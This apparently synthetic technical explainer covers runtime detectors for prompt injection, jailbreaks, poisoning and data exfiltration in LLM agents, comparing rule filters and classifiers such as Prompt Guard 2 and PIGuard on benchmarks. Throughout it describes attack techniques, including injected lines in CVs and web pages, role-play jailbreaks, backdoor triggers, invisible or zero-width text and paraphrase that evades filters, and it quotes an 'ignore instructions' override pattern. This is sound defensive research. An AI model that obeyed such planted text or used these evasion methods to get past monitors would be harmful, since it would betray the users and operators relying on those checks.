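# Runtime detection of prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and sensitive-data access in AI systems

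## What is attacked and where a detector can look

Runtime detection means monitoring a language-model system while it runs and flagging signs of an attack. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and web browsers to create agents, which are models that call tools, read the results and act on a user's behalf. A detector reads some part of the running system and returns a score or verdict on whether an attack is present. Operators use detectors to catch instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules, the effects of poisoned data, and attempts to reach sensitive data or send it out.

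How much a detector can do about any of these depends heavily on where it sits.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to check the company's travel policy, find her arrival time in Lisbon and email the hotel to confirm it. The software around the model places the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of her message, then fetches the travel policy from a document store and adds the text. The model then requests a calendar search, which returns an event. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, describes this loop for agents in general. The agent appends each tool output (the text that a tool returns) to its context before it decides on the next step. Here, the model next calls the email tool and then writes the employee a short reply. A log records these steps.

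| Point on the path | What a detector can read there | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools | Any harm from tampering, if the check runs before the agent starts |
| User message | The request and the earlier conversation | The model acting on the message at all |
| Retrieved document | The passage and the store it came from | The passage reaching the model |
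| Tool output | The event, email or web page, and the tool that returned it | The text reaching the model, though earlier tool calls have already run |
| Model computation | The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text | Any reply or action that has not yet left the system |
| Tool call | The tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient or a file | The action itself |
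| Reply | The text meant for the user | The user seeing it, if the system holds the text until the check ends |
| Log | The whole sequence, including calls that failed | Further damage, or a repeat |

A detector at one of the early points has the best chance of preventing harm, but it has the least evidence that harm will follow. For example, a detector that screens a calendar event has to judge a strange sentence in it without knowing whether the sentence will affect the model. The evidence is much better at the tool call, since an email to an unknown address with a payroll file attached is suspicious whatever text led to it. However, a check at that point has to finish before the call runs, and it covers only the actions that someone thought to check.

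Access to the model also determines what a detector can read. Whoever runs the model can read its activations, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't, so it works mostly with input and output text. For instance, Microsoft sells a detector called Prompt Shields that scans the user's input and tool responses.

A detector that reads the log acts last and prevents the least, but only the log shows the whole sequence at once. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. David C reasons that an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack in its early stages.

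### The four targets

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of someone with no authority over the task. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV, which the recruiter may never see, that tells the model to approve him for interview.

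A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model produce what its developer forbids. For example, a pupil might ask a school's AI homework tutor, which is instructed to give hints and never whole answers, to play a tutor without that rule. Microsoft's documentation lists this kind of role-play among the patterns that Prompt Shields covers, along with direct requests to drop the rules, invented conversation and encoded text.

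Poisoning means planting data in a training set, document store, agent memory or tool description so that a model later misbehaves. For example, an attacker might add reviews to a shop's training data that teach its model to praise one brand of kettle whenever a question contains a certain nonsense word. Behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that an attacker can offer a finished model with the backdoor already inside, and that backdoors can persist when the customer trains the model further. In either case, the planting is over before a runtime detector starts work, so the detector can only look for signs of it: a trigger in the input, a planted passage among the retrieved documents, or an odd change in the model's behaviour.

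Exfiltration is moving sensitive data to someone not entitled to it. For example, an assistant with access to staff records might answer a caterer's question about lunch and include a colleague's home address in the email. The exchange may contain no hostile text, because the violation depends on what data is sent and to whom. Exfiltration detectors therefore search for the sensitive data itself or track its flow from source to destination.

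These categories overlap because, for example, injection can be used for exfiltration. An attack that hides an instruction in an email to make an agent forward a file involves both. NIST lists indirect injection among the ways to compromise privacy, and also describes backdoor triggers that act as universal jailbreaks, where one trigger unlocks many different forbidden requests. The overlap helps defenders because a system that misses the instruction in the email may still catch the file being sent.

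The names for these attacks are not settled. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its 2026 list for language-model applications has separate entries for prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and data and model poisoning, but none for jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). In the previous edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields includes a feature formerly called jailbreak risk detection, which Microsoft has likewise described as a shield against "direct prompt injection attacks".

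Others object to this usage. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for doing so. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", which covers every case where the attacker is the system's main user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as different techniques, but acknowledges that many people use the words as synonyms.

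For anyone building or buying a detector, the important distinction is who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas in an indirect injection, an outsider attacks the user through an agent the user trusts. The same words can be innocent or hostile depending on their source. "Forget the earlier plan and book Friday instead" is an ordinary request from an employee but alarming on a hotel's web page. A detector that receives the words without their source cannot tell these cases apart. Two products labelled "prompt injection detection" may therefore perform quite different functions.

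### Why the model does not sort instructions from data itself

Ordinary software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field that should hold a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the field's contents separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the contents as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such remedy, because the system prompt, the employee's request, the travel policy and the calendar event all become one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. NIST also traces many of the vulnerabilities in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

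Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that state its role (system, user, tool and so on) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the model's internal states preserve these role distinctions. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers to identify the role from the model's activations, so the classifiers could learn only what the tags contributed. On real conversations, the classifiers' output followed the style of the text more than its tag. Text written like a user's message was classified as the user's even when it was tagged as tool output. This gives the NCSC's general argument a concrete mechanism, in which the tags are one of several cues that affect how the model interprets a text's role. The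 measurement needs access to a model's internal states, which closed commercial models do not expose.

The software around the model can reliably track which tool returned which text, even if the model mixes up the sources. It can therefore give a detector one tool output at a time, labelled with its origin. The detector's job is also narrower than the model's, since it only has to classify the text, not act on it. But many detectors are themselves language models reading text that an attacker wrote, so they can be confused in some of the same ways.

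### Detection among the other defences

Liu sorts defences against injection into three kinds. The first trains the model to ignore instructions that appear in data. The second designs the system so that untrusted text never reaches the component that plans actions. The third, detection, leaves the model and the agent unchanged and adds a separate check on the text that passes between them, which is why Liu calls detectors the easiest to adopt.

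Training makes a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, and detection makes the instruction less likely to get through. David C describes both, along with techniques that mark which text is data, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He prefers deterministic limits, meaning ordinary program code that constrains what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. He cites the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an assistant that reads mail from strangers should have only tools that a stranger could be allowed to use. He is also wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. OWASP has moved in the same direction. The announcement of its 2026 list (OWASP, 2026) quotes the project's founder, Steve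 Wilson, who wants security that starts from "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and puts enforceable controls around what a system can access and do.

Limits on an agent can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. He said that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because they already included the commands the hijacked agent needed. In others, the agent's own output redefined the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. Fogel called for live monitoring and automatic containment in addition to limits, because an agent's attack can unfold in minutes. The office assistant, for example, needs monitoring as well as limits because it must be able to send email to be useful, and a rule that permits email to hotels cannot establish whether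 the employee wanted a particular email sent.

### What an alarm sets off

A detector's verdict has no effect until software or a person acts on it. The system can block the whole request, drop the flagged item and let the agent continue without it, pause and ask a person to decide, or let everything proceed and alert whoever monitors the logs. Microsoft's product offers a "block" mode and an "annotate" mode, which records the detection without filtering anything. It returns separate fields for whether the detector found an attack and whether the system filtered the text. Its documentation suggests switching from block to annotate when false alarms become a nuisance. This stops the system from blocking harmless requests, but it also lets real attacks through.

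False alarms are harmful in agents because the flagged text is usually something the task needs. Liu describes a banking agent that has to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated." and PIGuard, a widely compared injection detector, gives this message its highest score, 1.00. If the deployment drops flagged outputs, the task fails even though there was no attack. Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs. This is strict, since an agent could often manage without one of twenty search results, but it suits short tasks in which every output matters.

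### Counting errors

Most detectors score each item and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless item. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can mislead because it includes thresholds that no operator would use. A detector that scores every attack above 95% of harmless items and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95. But if its threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless items (a 1% FPR), it catches no attacks, because the harmless items in the top 5% all score higher. Another detector might score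 half the attacks above every harmless item and scatter the other half at random among them. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches just over half of all attacks at 1% FPR. Liu therefore reports "TPR at 1% FPR", the share of attacks caught at that threshold.

The reason for caring so much about the low end is the base rate, the share of items that are attacks to begin with. The following figures are assumed, for illustration. An operator screens 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 100 carry an injection, with a detector that has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 80 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, which is 9,999. Of 10,079 alarms, 80 are real, or about 0.8%. In general, if p is the share of attacks in the traffic,

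share of alarms that are real = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

When p is one in ten thousand, false alarms far outnumber real ones. Raising the TPR to 100% would lift the share of real alarms only to about 1%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would lift it to about 7%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%.

| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless ten-output tasks that the detector stops |
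|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.008% | 80 | about 80 | 50% | 0.08% |

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the top row represents about 840 hours of work to find 80 attacks, and the detector misses the other 20. The real base rate is uncertain and must vary widely between an agent that reads the open web and one confined to an internal database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for OWASP's list, although recorded incidents are relatively few. This makes a low p plausible for ordinary traffic but does not supply a value, because recorded incidents are not a count of attempts.

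The last column of the table depends on the length of a task. If an agent reads ten harmless tool outputs and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, independently, the chance that all ten pass is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The detector therefore wrongly stops about 9.6% of such tasks.

Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification, and Liu's data allow a rough check. His test set from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, holds 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks, about three and a half per task. An early classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged 3.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks, close to the 12% that independence predicts for a task of average length. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, compared with a prediction of roughly 70%. PIGuard's errors may cluster in certain tasks,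 though the uneven length of the tasks could also explain part of the gap.

Low false-positive rates are hard to verify as well as hard to reach. Liu sets each 1% threshold on the same harmless items he uses for scoring, which, as he notes, favours the detectors. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, on traffic that may later change. Small samples also limit what a test can show. A detector that raises no false alarms on 339 harmless outputs could still, at 95% confidence, have a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.9%, which would mean about 8,800 false alarms on the million outputs in the example.

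## How text classifiers for injected instructions are built

A check on every email and web page that an agent reads has to be fast and cheap. Operators mostly use hand-written rules and small classifiers trained on examples of attacks, both of which take only the text as input.

### Rules and normalisation

A rule-based filter searches for patterns that its author wrote down, usually as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings. One expression can match "ignore", "disregard" or "forget" followed within a few words by "instructions". *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, gives the example of a filter that finds phone numbers and email addresses this way. Rules take almost no compute to run. An operator can add one on the day a new attack phrase appears, and can always see which rule raised an alarm.

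Patterns match characters, so a filter should first convert the text to a standard form, a step called normalisation. This removes zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen but can split a word so that a pattern no longer matches. It also replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and collapses odd spacing. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's open-source security tools for agents, describes a PDF with invisible text near the end that instructs the model to reveal the whole document. The text may be zero-width or white on white. Normalisation doesn't help with white text, because the colour is lost when software extracts the words, so a filter has to compare the extracted text with the page as a person would see it. Zero-width characters also have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling, so their presence alone is weak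 evidence of an attack.

Paraphrase, the weakness that David C pointed out, is a much harder problem. An attacker can tell a model that its earlier guidance no longer applies without using any word on the filter's list. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in his own open-source detector, prompt-shield, on three benchmarks with 8,276 attacks in total. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly override earlier instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler injections without override keywords. On another public set, from the company deepset, the rules scored 0.033 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the true-positive rate with the share of alarms that are real. If every alarm was real, that score means the rules caught under 2% of the attacks. A rule set's detection rate therefore depends heavily on how the test's attacks are phrased.

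Looser matching improves detection but also produces more false positives. Munirathinam added a detector that aligns the input with known attack phrases, much as biologists align gene sequences, and tolerates synonyms and inserted words. F1 on the deepset data rose to 0.378. On 339 harmless sentences full of attack-like vocabulary, false positives rose from 3 (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%). These results come from one developer's tests of his own tool, but this trade-off is expected when a pattern is widened.

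### From text to verdict

A trained classifier uses a function fitted to examples instead of the list of phrases. Suppose an agent fetches a hotel's web page. The classifier's tokeniser cuts the text into 1,300 tokens and gives each one a number. Many of these classifiers accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits the page into three segments.

An encoder then processes each segment. This is a neural network that, unlike a text-generating model, looks at the words on both sides of each token. It represents every token as a list of numbers and updates each list repeatedly using the others, so that "ignore" in "ignore the noise from the lift" ends up with different numbers from "ignore" in an attack. A final layer turns the result into two scores, z₀ for harmless and z₁ for hostile, and converts them into a probability:

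p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

With z₀ = −1 and z₁ = 2, for example, p is about 0.95.

The software then combines the segment scores into one. Suppose the three segments score 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01. Their average is 0.33, so the document would pass a threshold of 0.5, but their maximum is 0.95, so it would be flagged. Taking the maximum makes sense because one injected sentence is enough to do harm. But it also makes long documents more likely to cause a false alarm, just as tasks with many tool outputs are more likely to be stopped.

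Splitting can also cut an injected instruction in half, which overlapping segments help to prevent. Truncating the text at 512 tokens is worse, since the classifier never processes the rest. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for one user's retrained classifier, warns that when attackers append their text to a document, truncation has to remove the beginning and keep the end.

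### How training examples set the boundary

Developers start from an encoder that has already learned general language patterns from a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on texts labelled harmless (y = 0) or hostile (y = 1). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A hostile text that scores 0.99 adds a loss of 0.01, and one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

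For any group of texts that the classifier cannot tell apart, this formula gives the lowest average loss when p equals the hostile share of the group. It has no term for intent or harm. If the word "ignore" is the only feature a classifier has learned, and it appears in 900 hostile training texts and 100 harmless ones, the best score for any text with the word is 0.9. If the developers add 800 harmless texts that contain "ignore", the best score drops to 0.5, although no attack has changed. The boundary between harmless and hostile therefore depends on which texts of both kinds the developers collected, and the harmless ones are easy to neglect.

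The overall ratio of harmless to hostile training texts also affects what a score means. PIGuard, the detector that gave "Password updated." its highest score in Liu's tests, was trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, so roughly one text in five was hostile. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated to that mix but used on traffic where only one text in ten thousand is hostile, a score of 0.99 would correspond to about a 4% probability that the text is hostile, assuming the harmless and hostile texts themselves look the same as in training. Operators should therefore treat the output as a ranking and set the threshold on their own traffic. The retrained classifier's Hugging Face page gives a threshold of 0.9808, which its developer chose to keep false positives at or below 2%.

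### Prompt Guard 2

What a classifier flags depends on what its developers define as hostile. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard as a classifier with separate labels for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Microsoft's catalogue page for that version, advises developers to apply only the jailbreak label to users' messages, since users are entitled to give instructions. It recommends applying both labels to third-party content, because such content should not contain anything that looks like a prompt.

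Ordinary email often contains instructions. A hotel that writes "please confirm your arrival time" is giving one, but whether the agent should follow it depends on what the user asked for, and the classifier has no access to that request. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that trying to detect hijacking in general caused too many false positives for this reason. Meta dropped the injection label in version 2, released in April 2025. In the model's documentation, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta says it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

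The new version has two labels, benign and malicious. A text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or unlikely to work. This definition makes the labels much more consistent but narrows what the detector is meant to catch. For example, a line on a web page that asks the agent to forward the guest list to an outside address is labeled benign because it doesn't explicitly try to override earlier instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues leave such cases to a separate detector that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

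Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M. The larger model uses mDeBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. Its name refers to the 86 million parameters in the encoder's backbone, but the full model has about 0.3 billion. The smaller model uses DeBERTa-xsmall, which had no multilingual pretraining. Both read up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel. In the example on Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

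Meta trained the models on public collections of web text, user prompts and known attacks, plus synthetic injections, as well as attacks its testers had used against earlier versions. It also modified the tokeniser to resist attacks that insert spaces or break up words. A classifier trained on a word only as a single token may miss it in fragments, though the language model it protects can often process the word correctly.

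The loss function changed as well. For a harmless training text, cross-entropy always rewards a higher z₀, however certain the classifier already is. Moving from z₀ = 3 and z₁ = −3 to z₀ = 8 and z₁ = −8 lowers p from 0.0025 to about 0.0000001, which makes no practical difference but still reduces the loss. Meta therefore added a penalty based on energy, a quantity from earlier research on recognising unfamiliar inputs:

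E = −log(e^z₀ + e^z₁)

The same move takes E from about −3 to about −8. Penalising strongly negative energy on harmless texts removes the reward for extreme confidence, and so for memorising the particular features of the harmless training texts. The penalty is meant to reduce false alarms on kinds of harmless text the classifier has never seen. Meta describes it in words but does not give its exact form or weight.

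Meta tested the models on a private benchmark built from different datasets than the training data:

| Model | AUROC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | AUROC, multilingual | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The detector in the first row has an excellent AUROC but misses most attacks at a usable threshold. (The LlamaFirewall paper gives the 86M model's English AUROC as 0.98, apparently by mistake.) Meta credits the new loss function for the increase from 21.2% to 97.5%. That may be right, but the training data, the tokeniser and the definition of an attack also changed, and Meta reports no test that varies the loss alone. The benchmark also measures the narrower task of detecting explicit jailbreak techniques, so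 its results are weak evidence of how well the models detect injections that contain none.

### Over-defence and PIGuard

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) present a test for over-defence and a classifier meant to avoid it. They later renamed the classifier PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to its Hugging Face page.

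The test set, NotInject, consists of 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. To find these words, Li and Liu ranked the words in a harmless collection and an attack collection separately by frequency, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attack collection. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand for malicious content. The 339 tool outputs in Liu's AgentDojo test are a different set of texts.

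Li and Liu ran existing detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on attacks. Restated as error rates, their results were:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
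| GPT-4o, prompted to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged 24% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three. Because NotInject contains no attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model designed to recognise forbidden content, almost never raises one.

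PIGuard's training uses the remedy from the "ignore" example, but with an automatic way to find the words that need it. Li and Liu first trained a classifier in the ordinary way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged had to be a learned shortcut. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write harmless sentences around random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these sentences to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

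An earlier change had increased the need for this repair. Attacks inside formats such as CSV files and emails were rare in the researchers' data, so they generated 435 more across 17 formats. The classifier then caught 76% of attacks instead of 70%, but it also flagged 36% of NotInject instead of 25%, perhaps because they added only hostile examples in these formats. Retraining with the repair lowered the NotInject figure to 12.7% and slightly raised the share of attacks caught, to 77.4%.

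Li and Liu call this "mitigating over-defense for free", but in their experiments, using more generated sentences also reduced the share of attacks caught. With 500 generated sentences, the classifier caught 80.6% of attacks and flagged 25.4% of NotInject. With 2,000, it caught 71.1% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of NotInject. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, which somewhat inflates the reported result.

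NotInject may also overstate the retrained classifier's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair sentences and the test sentences, using the same prompt, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. On a separate collection of tricky harmless texts, the repair cut false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, claims a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. This is a relative gain in average accuracy, and a similar figure in the 2024 paper amounted to about 20 percentage points. PIGuard's 14.3% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless text is still far above what an agent can tolerate. Removing trigger-word shortcuts would not necessarily have helped with "Password updated.", which contains no obvious trigger word.

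### Surface heuristics

In January 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues, a group that included two PIGuard researchers, tested whether the problem goes beyond vocabulary. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* examines biases towards trigger words, late positions and unfamiliar topics. Only the trigger-word test covered separate classifiers. The other two tests used versions of Llama 3 and Mistral fine-tuned with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to resist injections. The results are still relevant to classifiers, because both kinds of defence learn from collections of attacks with repetitive patterns.

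To test the effect of trigger words, the researchers compared ordinary harmless texts with the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each, then deleted the trigger words and reran the detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Three trigger words | Same sentences, triggers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
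| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper says that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure is the gap between the first two columns for Lakera Guard, which compare different texts and involve three trigger words. The deletion test is better evidence because the rest of each sentence stays the same. Deletion has a strong effect on ProtectAI's classifier, reducing alarms by 30 points. Lakera Guard's alarms fall by only 11 points, so most of them had some other cause. Li and Liu also found in 2024 that Lakera Guard flagged only about 20% of these sentences with three trigger words, so the commercial service or its settings may have changed. Prompt Guard 2 does far better than its predecessor, which flagged all 113 sentences. However, it still flags 7.4% of ordinary text, which qualifies the results of Meta's private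 benchmark because an operator would need a stricter threshold to reach 1%.

The position test put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted a refusal whenever the model gave no recognisable answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original Llama 3. However, the Llama prompt placed the second question under a separate "input" heading. StruQ trains models to give less authority to text in data fields, so ignoring a question there may be an intended result of that training. The Mistral results are more convincing because both questions were in the same instruction. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones, while the original model refused under 3% of either.

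The evidence for topic bias is weak. The researchers reported that average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell after defensive training, with the largest drop, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ. They made no comparison with familiar topics, so the loss could reflect general damage to the model. Five of the six averages also match those from the two-question experiment, which suggests that the topic result may largely repeat the position result. The abstract's claim of drops of up to 40% does not match these figures.

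The position result suggests that developers should vary where attacks appear in training data and include harmless requests late in a text. If attacks always come last, a classifier trained with cross-entropy can lower its loss by treating a late position as a sign of an attack, just as it can with the word "ignore". Li, Yu and colleagues likewise propose adding harmless examples that resemble attacks, but say that the effect on detection is unclear. PIGuard's trial with 2,000 sentences suggests that too many such examples can make a classifier miss attacks.

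The harmless examples also need to come from the setting where the detector will run. A bank's tool outputs look very different from the chat prompts in public datasets, and Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on an application's own data. Kholkar and Ahuja (*CAPTURE*, 2025) generated attacks and harmless texts for specific application contexts and trained a classifier on them. They report far fewer misses and false alarms on their own context-specific tests, and good results on outside benchmarks.

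## What injection detectors catch inside agents

Public tests of injection detectors mostly use chat prompts and documents, but inside an agent a detector reads tool outputs, such as database records, search results and confirmation messages. In 2025, Mozilla.ai evaluated nine open guardrails and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, based on emails and tables from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections planted in documents. In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs and found that PIGuard missed almost every attack in one of his two agent benchmarks when he limited its false alarms.

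### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are known to contain no attack. Liu got them from two benchmarks that include a correct list of tool calls for every task. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office work, travel, banking and team chat. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Liu's software ran the listed calls in the simulated environments, without a language model, and recorded what each tool returned. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, all harmless because the environments contained no planted text.

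To get attacked outputs, he put one of AgentDojo's standard attack texts in every place where the benchmark lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. He labelled an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run. He had first tried searching each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo converts its outputs to YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and the conversion moves the line breaks in long passages. The search therefore labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless, so a detector that caught the attack would have seemed to raise a false alarm.

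τ-bench has no places for attacks, so Liu chose product names, which a seller writes on a real marketplace. He added attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, and obtained 584 injected outputs. For BIPIA, he followed the benchmark's own rules and inserted attacks at the start, middle or end of emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The AgentDojo comparison has two weaknesses. First, the attacks filled every available place, so the only outputs that stayed harmless are those no outsider could write in. These may also differ from the attacked outputs in length and kind. Second, the 585 harmless outputs appear to be 195 outputs counted three times, because Liu used three attack texts on the same replay. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only one or two of the 195 can trigger an alarm.

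### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The last four appeared in 2026. The first two result columns use each detector's default threshold, and the other three use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in the same benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
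|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
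| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of AgentDojo attacks and flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Its AUROC of 0.83 on this test does not show that some harmless outputs, such as "Password updated.", score higher than nearly all the attacks. A threshold high enough to let these outputs through would also let through nearly all the attacks.

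Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench), which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none. For detection at a 1% FPR, τ is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, so their rankings agree on about 64% of pairs. With only fifteen detectors, chance could easily produce a value that size.

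False-positive rates carry over much better. When detectors are ranked by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, the rankings have a Kendall's τ of 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of detectors are in the same order on both. Operators can measure false positives without any attacks by running a detector on their own agent's ordinary tool outputs. They should not rely on ordinary prose for this test, because false-positive rates on it can be much lower. ProtectAI's v2 classifier has a false-positive rate of about 1% on emails and about 0.5% on web pages, but 30.1% on AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% on τ-bench outputs.

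### The training-data audit

PIGuard's developers published its training examples, and Horizon-Labs published the script that assembles its training set from public datasets. Liu searched both training sets for exact copies of benchmark text.

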